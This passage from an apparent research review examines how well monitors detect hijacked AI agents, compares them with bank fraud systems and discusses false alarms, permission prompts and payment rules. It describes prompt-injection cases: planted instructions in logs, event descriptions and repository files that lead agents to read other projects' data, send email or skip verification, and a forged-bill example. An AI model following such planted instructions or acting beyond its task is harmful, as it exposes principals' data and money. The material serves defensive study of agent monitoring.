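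The participants' answers are also an unreliable guide to what is safe. At least once, 97% of them shared data that a task didn't need. When they wrongly believed that a task required certain data, they let the assistant share it 78% of the time. A system trained on these answers would learn to approve requests that only look necessary, and a skilled attacker would make a planted request look necessary.

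Wu and colleagues studied one short session of imagined tasks, so their results can't show whether people's preferences stay the same for months. They also asked only about sharing data. Even if Ruth always lets her assistant give her account number to an invoicing tool, an operator can infer little from that about whether she would approve a particular payment.

### The systems that companies run

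Salesforce uses behavioural baselines at a large scale. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a talk given at a security conference in March 2026, described a system that reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. According to the talk's summary, the system monitors 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day.

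The system keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. It records how often an agent queries the database in a session, what share of the available data it takes, and whether it touches fields that agents rarely use or that contain personal information. It then measures how many standard deviations the session is from each baseline. A session that is unusual against all three is less likely to be a false alarm than one that is unusual only for the user.

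Baselines for each agent produced far fewer false alarms than baselines for each user, because an agent built for one job is more predictable than a person. Such an agent also builds up a history quickly. The 1.8 million prompts average about 150 per active agent a day, so the 14 days Salesforce allows for a new agent's behaviour to stabilise would cover about 2,100 prompts. Ruth's assistant, however, does many jobs for one person. Its baseline would be nearly the same as hers, so an operator couldn't use one to check the other.

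The published figures don't show how well the system detects attacks. Fewer than 30 alerts a day is a manageable workload, but that would be true even if the alerts were chosen at random. If one prompt in 100,000 led to abuse, there would be 18 cases a day, and the system might catch all of them or none. The summary gives no detection rate, precision or number of missed attacks. According to the summary, the team was still scoring past alerts for accuracy and planned to test the system with staged attacks before letting it shut down sessions automatically. At the time of the talk, detection took 12 to 24 hours, which is too slow to stop a hijacked agent from sending emails or money.

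Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, relies less on history. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical models pick out unusual sessions, a language model judges whether they are suspicious, and a further analysis examines individual tool calls. The service looks for misused tools, abused privileges, endless loops and agents that depart from their assigned role. The documentation describes no baseline for each user and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Like Salesforce's system, the service analyses logs while the agent keeps running, so it can report a harmful action but doesn't hold it for approval.

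Unlike Salesforce, Google requires customers to record the full prompts and responses. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of why that might help. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. It breaks no explicit rule and causes no errors. The calls could be part of a stock check or an attempt to copy the catalogue for a competitor, and the conversation may show which. Google is also developing a way for customers to describe in ordinary language what counts as an anomaly in their business, and to test those descriptions on past traffic.

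## How well detectors catch hijacked agents

Salesforce and Google publish no detection rates for their agent monitors, so the best evidence comes from researchers who ran detectors on recorded or simulated sessions. Most of these detectors compare a session with pooled records, one agent's past runs or the user's request. One recent experiment also gave each principal a separate profile.

### A detector modelled on payment fraud

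Yu and Guo (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, borrowed directly from payment fraud detection. Their detector runs before each tool call and describes the session so far with 42 numbers. Of these, 31 cover the current prompt, the session's retries and refusals, the proposed tool and any outside content the agent has read. The other eleven, the trajectory features, adapt common fraud signals:

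| Fraud signal | Version for agents |
|---|---|
| Burst of activity | Share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool |
| Accumulating risk | Total risk of the tools used so far, and whether it keeps rising |
| New device | Email recipient or file path missing from a reference profile |
| Suspicious combination | Number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside |

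A model made of many small decision trees turns the 42 numbers into a risk score. The system allows low-scoring actions, blocks high-scoring ones and restricts those in between, for example by asking the user to confirm.

Yu and Guo found no public collection of labelled multi-turn sessions, so they generated 12,000 from templates. Half of the test sessions were attacks. In the simplest kind, the agent reads a sensitive file in one turn and emails it to an outsider in the next. The others put harmless steps in between, move gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools, or read several sensitive files in a row before sending. A single turn therefore reveals little, which hurt the classifier that read only the current one:

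| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text classifier, current turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Text classifier, last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Fraud-style detector | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The detection rate is lower than the share of attacks stopped because it counts every turn of an attack, including early turns that still look harmless. To stop an attack, the detector only has to flag any one of the turns before the damage happens.

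The trajectory features contributed much of the detector's performance. In a separate comparison, the full detector stopped 94% of attacks. It stopped 76% without those eleven features and 87% with only those features. Removing the counts of retries and repeated actions lowered the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.65, while removing the trajectory features lowered it to 0.68.

This test suited the detector unusually well. Yu and Guo counted an outcome as unsafe if the agent read a sensitive file and made an outside transfer, or if it ran an unauthorised privileged command. One of the detector's features measures the gap between that kind of read and transfer. The training and test sessions also came from the same templates. A hijacked assistant that pays a forged bill or marks an email as read would show none of these patterns.

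The fraud-style detector's precision of 0.90 also depends on how common the attacks were. If about half the turns in the test came from attacks, that precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. With that false-alarm rate, only about 16% of the detector's alerts would be real if 2% of turns came from attacks. Assuming the same test mix, the classifier that read three turns had a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, so roughly two thirds of its alerts would be real at the 2% attack rate. The fraud-style detector is faster and stops more attacks, but an operator might prefer the classifier where attacks are rare.

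The flag for new recipients isn't a personal baseline, because its reference profile pools all the harmless training sessions. It would treat Ruth's oldest client as new if nobody in the training data had written to that address. It would also treat an address she had never used as familiar if other people in the data had written to it. Yu and Guo removed this flag only together with the other trajectory features, so their results don't show what it contributed.

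### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Detectors are usually tested on data that contains many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' action records. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations did not include a test on a second benchmark or source.

The team then trained its own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They set each threshold on the training data, as an operator would have to, and calculated the precision at a prevalence of 2%. For AUROC, 0.5 is chance:

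| What the detector reads | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length and variety of tools | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% |
| General behaviour and which tools the agent used | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| General behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| All the text in the session | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |

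The last row shows how a benchmark can make a detector look better than it is. AgentDrift's generator used a separate template for each category of session, and the detector learned to recognise the templates. The detector's strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which occurred in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones.

Precision also varied with the kind of harmless session in the test. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were easy to mistake for attacks, like Ruth's holiday deposit. An operator whose principals often make unusual but legitimate requests should expect more false alerts than a benchmark of routine tasks would suggest.

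A detector that reads tool sequences can also fail when an operator adds new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of the tool names. With all the names visible, the sequence detector was the best at ranking attacks above normal activity, and the detector limited to general behaviour was the worst. The order started to reverse when about half the names were hidden. With every name hidden, the sequence detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-alarm rate had risen from 4.5% to 74%, while the general detector's AUROC stayed at 0.830.

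The false alarms came mostly from how the sequence detector was trained. It represents each tool as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, with one spare list for unknown tools. No unknown tools appeared in training, so the spare list never acquired useful values, and sessions full of unknown tools received high scores. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, false alarms stayed between 5% and 7%. The detector still became worse at ranking attacks above normal sessions, with an AUROC of 0.794 when all the names were hidden.

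The detectors transferred even less well to another benchmark. The team trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Every detector had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Detectors of the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks are detectable.

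The 0.996 score of the detector that reads all the text is less impressive than it sounds. Five fixed phrases occurred in almost every attacked AgentDojo session and in no harmless one, so a detector could score well just by recognising them. Yu and Guo's high scores call for the same caution because they also come from a single synthetic source.

### Learning what one agent normally does

If detectors transfer this badly, an operator might do better to build one from records of its own agent's normal runs, as several systems do. *AgentGuardian* (2026), for example, observes an agent in a staging phase and then restricts it to the sequences of actions it performed there.

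*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) profiled two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The system arranges each agent's tools in levels by the order in which normal runs use them, then cuts the runs into short units. A language model summarises when each unit is appropriate, such as choosing orthopaedics for knee or arm pain. The system flags a new run if it contains a unit not seen in the normal runs, or a familiar unit in the wrong circumstances.

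The second check matters because an attacker can keep the usual order of steps and change their content. Half of the 300 abnormal runs for each agent differed from normal runs only in content. For the hospital agent, the system's best version detected 96% of abnormal runs with a precision of 97%. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, detected 78% when used without the learned rules. About half the test runs were abnormal, so the false-alarm rate was about 3%. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, precision would fall to about 37%. Some of the abnormal runs imitated ordinary faults, such as a tool sending a patient with a cough to psychiatry, rather than attacks.

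Liu and colleagues also tested the system in staged attacks on a technology company's agent, which looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed steps. In one attack, a file planted in a public code repository made the agent write its report before running the final verification. The system caught 132 of 140 attacks on the sequence of steps. They give no false-alarm rate for this trial, so it shows that the method can catch such attacks but not how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

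Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, covered a wider range of work with seven agents, for banking, messaging, travel, office tasks, coding, daily life and shopping. Their system records where the agent got each detail of an action. An account number might come from the user's request, from her saved contacts or from an email that a stranger could have written. The system then applies up to three checks:

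1. A classifier trained on normal and hijacked runs scores the action from its position in the sequence and the origins of its details. It allows low scores and blocks high ones.
2. If the score is in the middle, the system compares recipients, accounts and similar details with a list of values from past normal runs. It allows the action if the details are familiar or come from a trusted source.
3. A language model judges the remaining cases against the user's request and an excerpt of the text that supplied the details.

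On 5,380 recorded runs, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, about 35% of its alerts would be real. The classifier handled 96.1% of actions by itself, the language model handled 3.1%, and the list of past values, the part most like a personal baseline, handled only 0.8%.

The list contributed little partly because familiar recipients are not always safe. In the office tasks, a contact called Lily White is a genuine correspondent in some runs and the recipient of an attacker's message in others. Including her on the list lets the attack through, but excluding her blocks genuine emails. Sequeira and Iqbal's system sends the suspicious message to the language model, which blocks it because the user never asked to email anyone. The researchers acknowledge that even this doesn't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a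 real one, such as Ruth's forged bill.

Results were much worse on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained the system on the tasks they had generated, then tested it on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, using the same seven agents. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs, and fewer than half for the shopping agent. If 2% of runs were attacks, only about 5% of alerts would be for real attacks.

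Some of the new tasks used tools in combinations that the system had never encountered. The wording of the requests also mattered. In most of the generated tasks, the user stated at least one sensitive detail, such as the account to pay. In the original tasks, the user told the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so the account number came from text an attacker could have written. Sequeira and Iqbal consider the original wording unrealistic, but Ruth words her requests the same way when she asks her assistant to pay whatever is due.

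All these profiles describe an agent rather than a person. They suit agents with one job, and Sequeira and Iqbal say their system is not meant for general-purpose assistants. Thousands of principals might use Ruth's assistant for different purposes, so a profile of its normal behaviour would be another pooled baseline.

### Checking an action against the request

The main alternative is to compare an agent's actions with the task it was given, which requires no behavioural history. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which concerns agents on shared supercomputers, gives an example of why this could work. A user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one project, and an instruction planted in the log makes the agent read another project's files. The user may belong to both projects, so her account permits every step, and reading the second project's files may even be part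 of her routine. The hijacking can still be detected because the task didn't require the agent to read those files.

AlignmentCheck, the monitor that checks each action against the user's request, was the only detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study that worked well on a benchmark without having been trained on one. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly too high, because Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

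The monitor ranked sessions well but still raised many false alerts. With Llama and its standard decision rule, it flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of harmless ones, which would raise precision to 32%. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and its precision was 5.4%. An operator would therefore have to measure false alerts on its own traffic, even though the monitor doesn't need to be trained on that traffic.

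*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a stricter version. A language model turns the user's request into a plan before the agent reads any outside text, so instructions planted in that text can't change the plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any details the request fixes, such as a named recipient, and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan, which takes a few millionths of a second.

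In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan includes looking up the calendar and contacts. The event's description contains a planted instruction to send an email, and the agent tries to follow it. The check blocks the call because sending email is not in the plan.

Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, an older model, on 76 tasks that he had not used to develop the method:

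| What the plan restricts | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | 45.7% | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16% |
| Tools and details | 4.3% | 33% |
| Tools, details and order | 2.0% | 40% |
| Tools and details, with lookups of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 25% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection, while enforcing the order of steps added little protection and caused more false alarms. Exempting lookups reduced false alarms without letting more attacks succeed, because the harm usually came later, when the agent wrote or sent something. This exemption initially covered only tools that read the user's own data. When Shavit also exempted fetching web pages, more attacks succeeded, because an agent can leak information in the address of the page it requests.

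False alarms fell further when a reasoning model reviewed each flagged call without seeing the outside text that might contain an attack. In the version that exempted lookups and ignored the order of steps, the model cleared a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the 226 harmful ones. The share of harmless tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, so about one harmless task in five would still interrupt the user or her operator.

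AgentDojo includes a simpler defence that did nearly as well, a filter in which a language model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. With it, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. These figures come from full runs in which the agent could adapt to having fewer tools. Shavit's replays assume that a blocked agent gives up, which probably overstates both the protection and the disruption.

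Newer models also resist more injections, so such checks have fewer attacks to stop. In Shavit's live test with GPT-5.2, the planted instructions failed in all 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks to prevent. His results apply to agents that fall for injections about as often as the older GPT-4o did.

Plans can restrict only what the request specifies, and 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans left the details open. If Ruth asks her assistant to pay whatever is due, the plan must allow payments without naming the accounts, so it wouldn't block payment of the forged bill.

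### A personal baseline on the same sessions

Shavit also tested personal profiles on twelve simulated principals. He divided 40 AgentDojo office tasks into four groups, mostly email, calendar, files and other work, and gave each principal her own mix of these groups and her own pace of work. He then combined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 tool calls, and built each principal's profile from 24 earlier sessions.

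The profile described the last 20 calls by how often the agent used each tool, how varied the tools' arguments were and how much time passed between calls. The anomaly score was the same kind of distance that Weston and colleagues used for card accounts. Shavit compared this profile with one based only on the current session and with the plan check, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 5%. In some sessions another person took over the account, suddenly or gradually. In others, an attacker hijacked the agent during one or two tasks:

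| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from the principal's earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Profile from the current session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Check against the task | 5% | 5% | 76% |

Flagging 5% of calls at random would catch 5% of the attacks. The personal profile therefore detected impostors somewhat better than chance, but hijacked agents barely better than chance. The plan check caught most hijacked calls but was useless against impostors, because an impostor's own requests determine the plan.

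The same pattern was weaker in Banksealer's results for transfers within Italy, where its personal profiles caught half as many redirected payments as payments made with stolen credentials.

Combining the two methods didn't help much. When Shavit added the plan check's recent verdicts to the personal profile, the profile caught 12% of hijacked calls, up from 7%, but the plan check alone caught 76%. The profile's detection of sudden takeovers fell from 24% to 20%.

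This is poor evidence against personal baselines in general, because the profile omitted the most useful information. It recorded how varied the arguments were, but not whom Ruth pays, how much she usually sends or which account belongs to which supplier. One hijacked call among 20 also barely changes how often the agent uses each tool. The principals were imaginary and drew on the same 40 tasks, so their habits overlapped more than a translator's and an accountant's would. Shavit says a richer profile might do better.

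The experiment also had no pooled profile for comparison. No published study appears to have tested the same detector on hijacked agents with personal profiles and, separately, with a pooled one, as Carminati and colleagues did for bank transfers, so the gain from a personal baseline is unmeasured for agents. In the closest result, Wu and colleagues predicted what users would permit more accurately when their system had each user's own answers, but that study involved no attacks.

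A useful comparison would focus on hijackings that a task check misses, since an operator can already run one without storing anyone's history. Shavit's sessions contained only 59 hijacked calls that passed the plan check, too few to rule out a small benefit from adding behavioural scores. A better test would include many attacks such as forged bills, where the action is allowed by the request and looks wrong only when compared with the principal's past dealings.

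## False alarms and what follows an alert

When hijackings are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. The harm from a false alert depends on what the system does next. Ruth can answer a question on her phone in ten seconds, but if the system blocks her deposit on the day it is due, she may lose the holiday house.

### Alerts for one assistant

Suppose Ruth's assistant takes 200 actions a day, such as opening messages and paying bills, and attackers control one action in 100,000. That rate matches the earlier estimate of one hijacked session in 10,000 if each session has ten actions and each attack hijacks one of them. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of hijacked actions and 0.1% of legitimate ones.

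Ruth would get a false alarm about every five days. Attackers would hijack her assistant about once in 500 days, and the detector would catch a hijacking about once in 625. The precision would be

$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.8}{0.00001 \times 0.8 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.8\%,$$

or about 125 false alerts for each real one. Changing one number at a time gives:

| What changes | One false alarm every | One real alert every | Precision |
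|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 days | 625 days | 0.8% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 5 days | 500 days | 1.0% |
| Detection rate of 40% | 5 days | 1,250 days | 0.4% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | Half a day | 625 days | 0.08% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 50 days | 625 days | 7.4% |
| One hijacked action in 10,000 | 5 days | 63 days | 7.4% |
| One hijacked action in 1,000,000 | 5 days | 17 years | 0.08% |
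| 2,000 actions a day | Half a day | 63 days | 0.8% |

Better detection hardly improves the precision, while a false-alarm rate ten times lower improves it about ninefold.

Even 0.1% is optimistic, since most of the agent detectors described above wrongly flagged several per cent of legitimate sessions. If attackers hijacked one session in 1,000, one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained would raise about 250 alerts for each hijacking it caught. Schonlau and colleagues' false alarms came in long runs rather than at regular intervals, so Ruth might hear nothing for two months and then get ten alerts in the week she starts working for a new client.

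Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer networks. Axelsson's example is an office with a couple of dozen users whose machines log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real, but that share would fall to about 2% if it wrongly flagged one record in 1,000.

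Axelsson expected the office's single security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before that point, even if the officer had time to investigate them all. These frequencies were assumptions, but the argument holds as long as attacks are far rarer than normal activity. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would log more records without attracting more intruders. The same could happen with agents. If an update makes Ruth's assistant take twice as many steps for the same work, her false alarms double even though her risk of an attack hasn't changed.

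The load is heavier for an operator whose staff review the alerts. A thousand assistants like Ruth's would produce 200 false alerts a day and one or two real ones. Worldline's investigators, who handle 100 alerts a day, could check only half of them. Resolving an agent's alert may also take longer than a phone call about a card payment. Pogorelec reports that investigating unusual activity can take hours, and quotes a security chief on how hard it is to audit an agent that ran for 30 seconds. The team may see the network traffic without being able to tell which agent produced it. At an hour per alert, the operator would need about 25 full-time analysts to review them all.

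### Legitimate payments that banks decline

Central banks publish detailed fraud statistics, but none appears to publish how many legitimate payments banks decline by mistake. Estimates come from research firms and companies that sell payment services, and they differ. Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, estimated that false declines affected one in 15 consumers in 2017. The payment processor Fiserv, writing in the ABA Banking Journal (2020), estimated that one in six cardholders had ever experienced one.

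Estimates of the cost are weaker still. In a widely quoted 2015 report, the research firm Javelin valued wrongly declined sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. These amounts aren't directly comparable, because stolen money is a loss to somebody, while a customer whose purchase is declined may try again or use another card.

Two studies suggest that customers forgive an occasional false alarm more easily than a series of them. Fiserv studied 20 million American debit cardholders and found that a fifth stopped using a card after repeated false declines. In FICO's *Survey* of British consumers, just over 60% had stayed positive or neutral about their provider after a declined purchase, but 34% said they would take their business elsewhere after two or three. However, FICO sells fraud detection, and people's answers about what they would do are less reliable than records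 of what they did.

### Using history to clear honest payments

A personal baseline can reduce false alarms as well as catch fraud. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, using card payments from the Spanish bank BBVA. They trained two random forest models. The first used only details of the current payment, such as the amount, terminal and merchant's country. The second also used summaries of the card's earlier payments, including the average amount, the usual time between payments and the number of different countries.

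The researchers compared both versions with the risk scores from BBVA's existing system on 1.85 million payments, setting thresholds to catch about 89% of frauds. In a further version, they multiplied each fraud probability by the amount of the payment before choosing the threshold:

| Detector | False alarms | Precision | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing scores | 289,124 | 12% | €319,000 | €125,000 |
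| Payment details only | 162,302 | 19% | €96,000 | €819,000 |
| Payment details and card history | 53,592 | 41% | €39,000 | €639,000 |
| The same, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 22% | €184,000 | €72,000 |

Adding the card's history removed two thirds of the random forest's false alarms and barely changed its detection rate. A payment that looks suspicious in general may be routine for the person making it. This is some of the clearest evidence for profiling individual customers, because the type of model and the payments were the same with and without the history.

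The version with 53,592 false alarms raised fewer than BBVA's existing scores but cost the bank more in total, because it missed more of the expensive frauds. Weighting by amount lowered the total cost to €255,000, compared with €445,000 for the existing scores, and still reduced false alarms by 54%.

These costs depend on a false alarm costing the bank little. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the wrongly declined purchases would succeed on a second try, and that the bank would lose only its 1.75% fee on the rest. A wrongly declined €100 purchase then costs the bank about 88 cents, while a missed €100 fraud costs it €100. The bank could therefore decline 114 honest purchases to stop one fraud of the same size without losing money. This calculation leaves out the merchant's lost sale and the customer's annoyance.

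The precision figures would not apply to the whole bank. Every card in the test had been used fraudulently, and about 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full records. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 41% to about 0.4%. Wedge and colleagues had not yet tried the system on live payments.

Such a profile could also take less work to maintain, because precision fell by only 0.05 when the researchers updated the history once every 35 days. An agent's operator might recalculate Ruth's usual payees and amounts once a month, although they would need more recent data to notice a sudden burst of activity.

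### From a score to a response

An alert doesn't have to stop anything. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a flagged action is a hijacking, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $r$ the chance that a response prevents the loss. The response is worth its cost $c$ when

$$\pi\, r\, L > c.$$

At a precision of 0.8%, the expected loss from a flagged €400 payment is about €3.20. If Ruth could recognise every hijacked payment, asking her would be worth ten seconds of her time, even though she would approve 125 of every 126 flagged payments. Blocking the payment would not be worth the half hour she would spend sorting it out.

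The value of $\pi$ rises with the anomaly score, so an operator can set several thresholds and respond more strongly to higher scores:

| Response | If the payment is a hijacking | If the payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and record | The money goes, but Ruth can trace it later | No cost |
| Ask | Ruth can refuse it | A short interruption, or a long wait if she is asleep |
| Delay | Ruth or the operator has time to notice | It may arrive late |
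| Limit | She loses only the amount the limit allows | She pays the rest herself |
| Block | No money leaves | She pays it herself or misses the deadline |

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for rare attacks as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Waiting suits a payment to a holiday landlord better than an urgent reply to a client, and it helps only if the system holds the action in the meantime.

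The European Union plans to combine delays with limits. Under a new Payment Services Regulation, described in The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), customers will be able to set a maximum for each payment or period. If they raise a limit by phone or app, the increase will take effect only after a delay, which is four hours by default. They will be able to shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change will take effect only after the existing delay has passed. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

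The same design would suit Ruth's assistant. If a planted email caused it to raise its own payment limit, she would have four hours to notice, as long as the operator notified her through a channel the assistant couldn't control.

Blocking an action can also cause little disruption if the agent finds another way to do the job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most of its coding agent's permission questions with an automatic check. When the check blocks an action, it returns the reason with an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

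The check has two stages. A fast filter flagged 8.5% of legitimate actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. A slower model then reconsidered the flagged actions and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. At 200 actions a day, that rate would still mean almost one wrong block a day, but the agent would usually handle it without interrupting the user.

The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 simulated data thefts. It judges actions against the user's request and a list of dangerous actions, without a baseline of the user's usual behaviour. Its retries would suit some of Ruth's tasks better than others, because a coding agent can often reach the same result by a different command, but there may be only one way to pay a deposit into a landlord's account.

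### When payments may skip the check

European banks already adjust their checks to the risk of each payment, and can skip strong authentication for low-risk remote payments. To use this exemption under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payment company must calculate a risk score for each payment, based partly on a personal baseline of the customer's past spending. It can't use the exemption if it finds abnormal behaviour, an unusual device or location, signs of malware, a known fraud pattern or a recipient in a high-risk location.

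The company's own record decides how large an exempt payment can be. The regulation's annex, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a maximum fraud rate for each size:

| Exempt payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, remote cards | Maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments of one type divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. Fraud counts even if the company later recovers the money. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the calculation includes both payments with strong authentication and exempt ones. A company whose card fraud rate matched the 2024 European average of 0.091% could exempt only payments of up to €100 from strong authentication.

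If a company's rate goes above the maximum, it must report this to the authorities immediately. If the rate stays above it for two consecutive quarters, the company must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again once the rate has been at or below the maximum for a quarter. The rule gives companies a reason to ask customers less often and to make sure the payments they allow without asking are safe. Criminals also respond to the rule, and the EBA reports that new types of fraud often target exempt payments.

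A regulator could set a similar condition for agents. Ruth's assistant might pay up to €100 without asking as long as its operator's hijacking rate stayed below a fixed level. The rule works for banks because customers report missing money, but leaked emails often go unnoticed, so an operator that misses most hijackings could have the lowest recorded rate. A regulator would need another source of evidence, such as regular staged attacks, before it could trust the rate.

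### How people answer permission questions

A step-up check prevents a hijacking only if the principal refuses the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In Ruth's example, 99.2% of the flagged actions are legitimate, so she would almost always be right if she approved everything without reading it, and each harmless request gives her another reason to stop reading.

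Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked in a coding environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

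Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Ruth were no more attentive than the average tester, a detector that flagged 80% of hijackings and then asked her would prevent only 11% of them, or 4% once her refusal rate fell to 5%. The expected benefit of asking her about a flagged €400 payment would drop from €3.20 to 43 cents at the average refusal rate and 16 cents at the 5% rate.

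Ruth might do better than these testers. They weren't risking their own files or money, and shell commands are harder to judge than a payment. She would also get one question every five days instead of dozens in one session, although the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

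The content of an approval request may matter as much as its frequency. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of them probably want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does show that people will read and reject a proposal. Ruth learns almost nothing from "Allow payment of €400?", but a request that mentions the supplier's usual account gives her a reason to refuse. A personal baseline can supply that detail even when its score is too weak to justify a block.

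Some users avoid permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users of Claude Code had rules allowing practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A bank customer who gets too many false alarms may change cards, but an agent's user can keep the agent and turn off its protection. The operator would then lose the true alerts too.

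An "always allow" button for one payee is safer than switching off all checks, but attackers can exploit it too. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, criminals get victims to add a fraudulent account to their bank's list of trusted payees. An operator could reduce this risk by letting Ruth add trusted payees only outside the assistant and after a delay.

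### Why banks can tolerate missed fraud

A bank can set thresholds that let some fraud through because each payment has a known maximum loss and somebody can often repay the victim. Under European law, if a criminal makes a payment without the customer's permission, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day after she reports it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Payment services* (2026), explains how far this duty goes. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the criminal took about €700. The bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that the bank must refund her immediately, but may recover the money later if it can prove gross negligence. The bank may withhold the immediate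 refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

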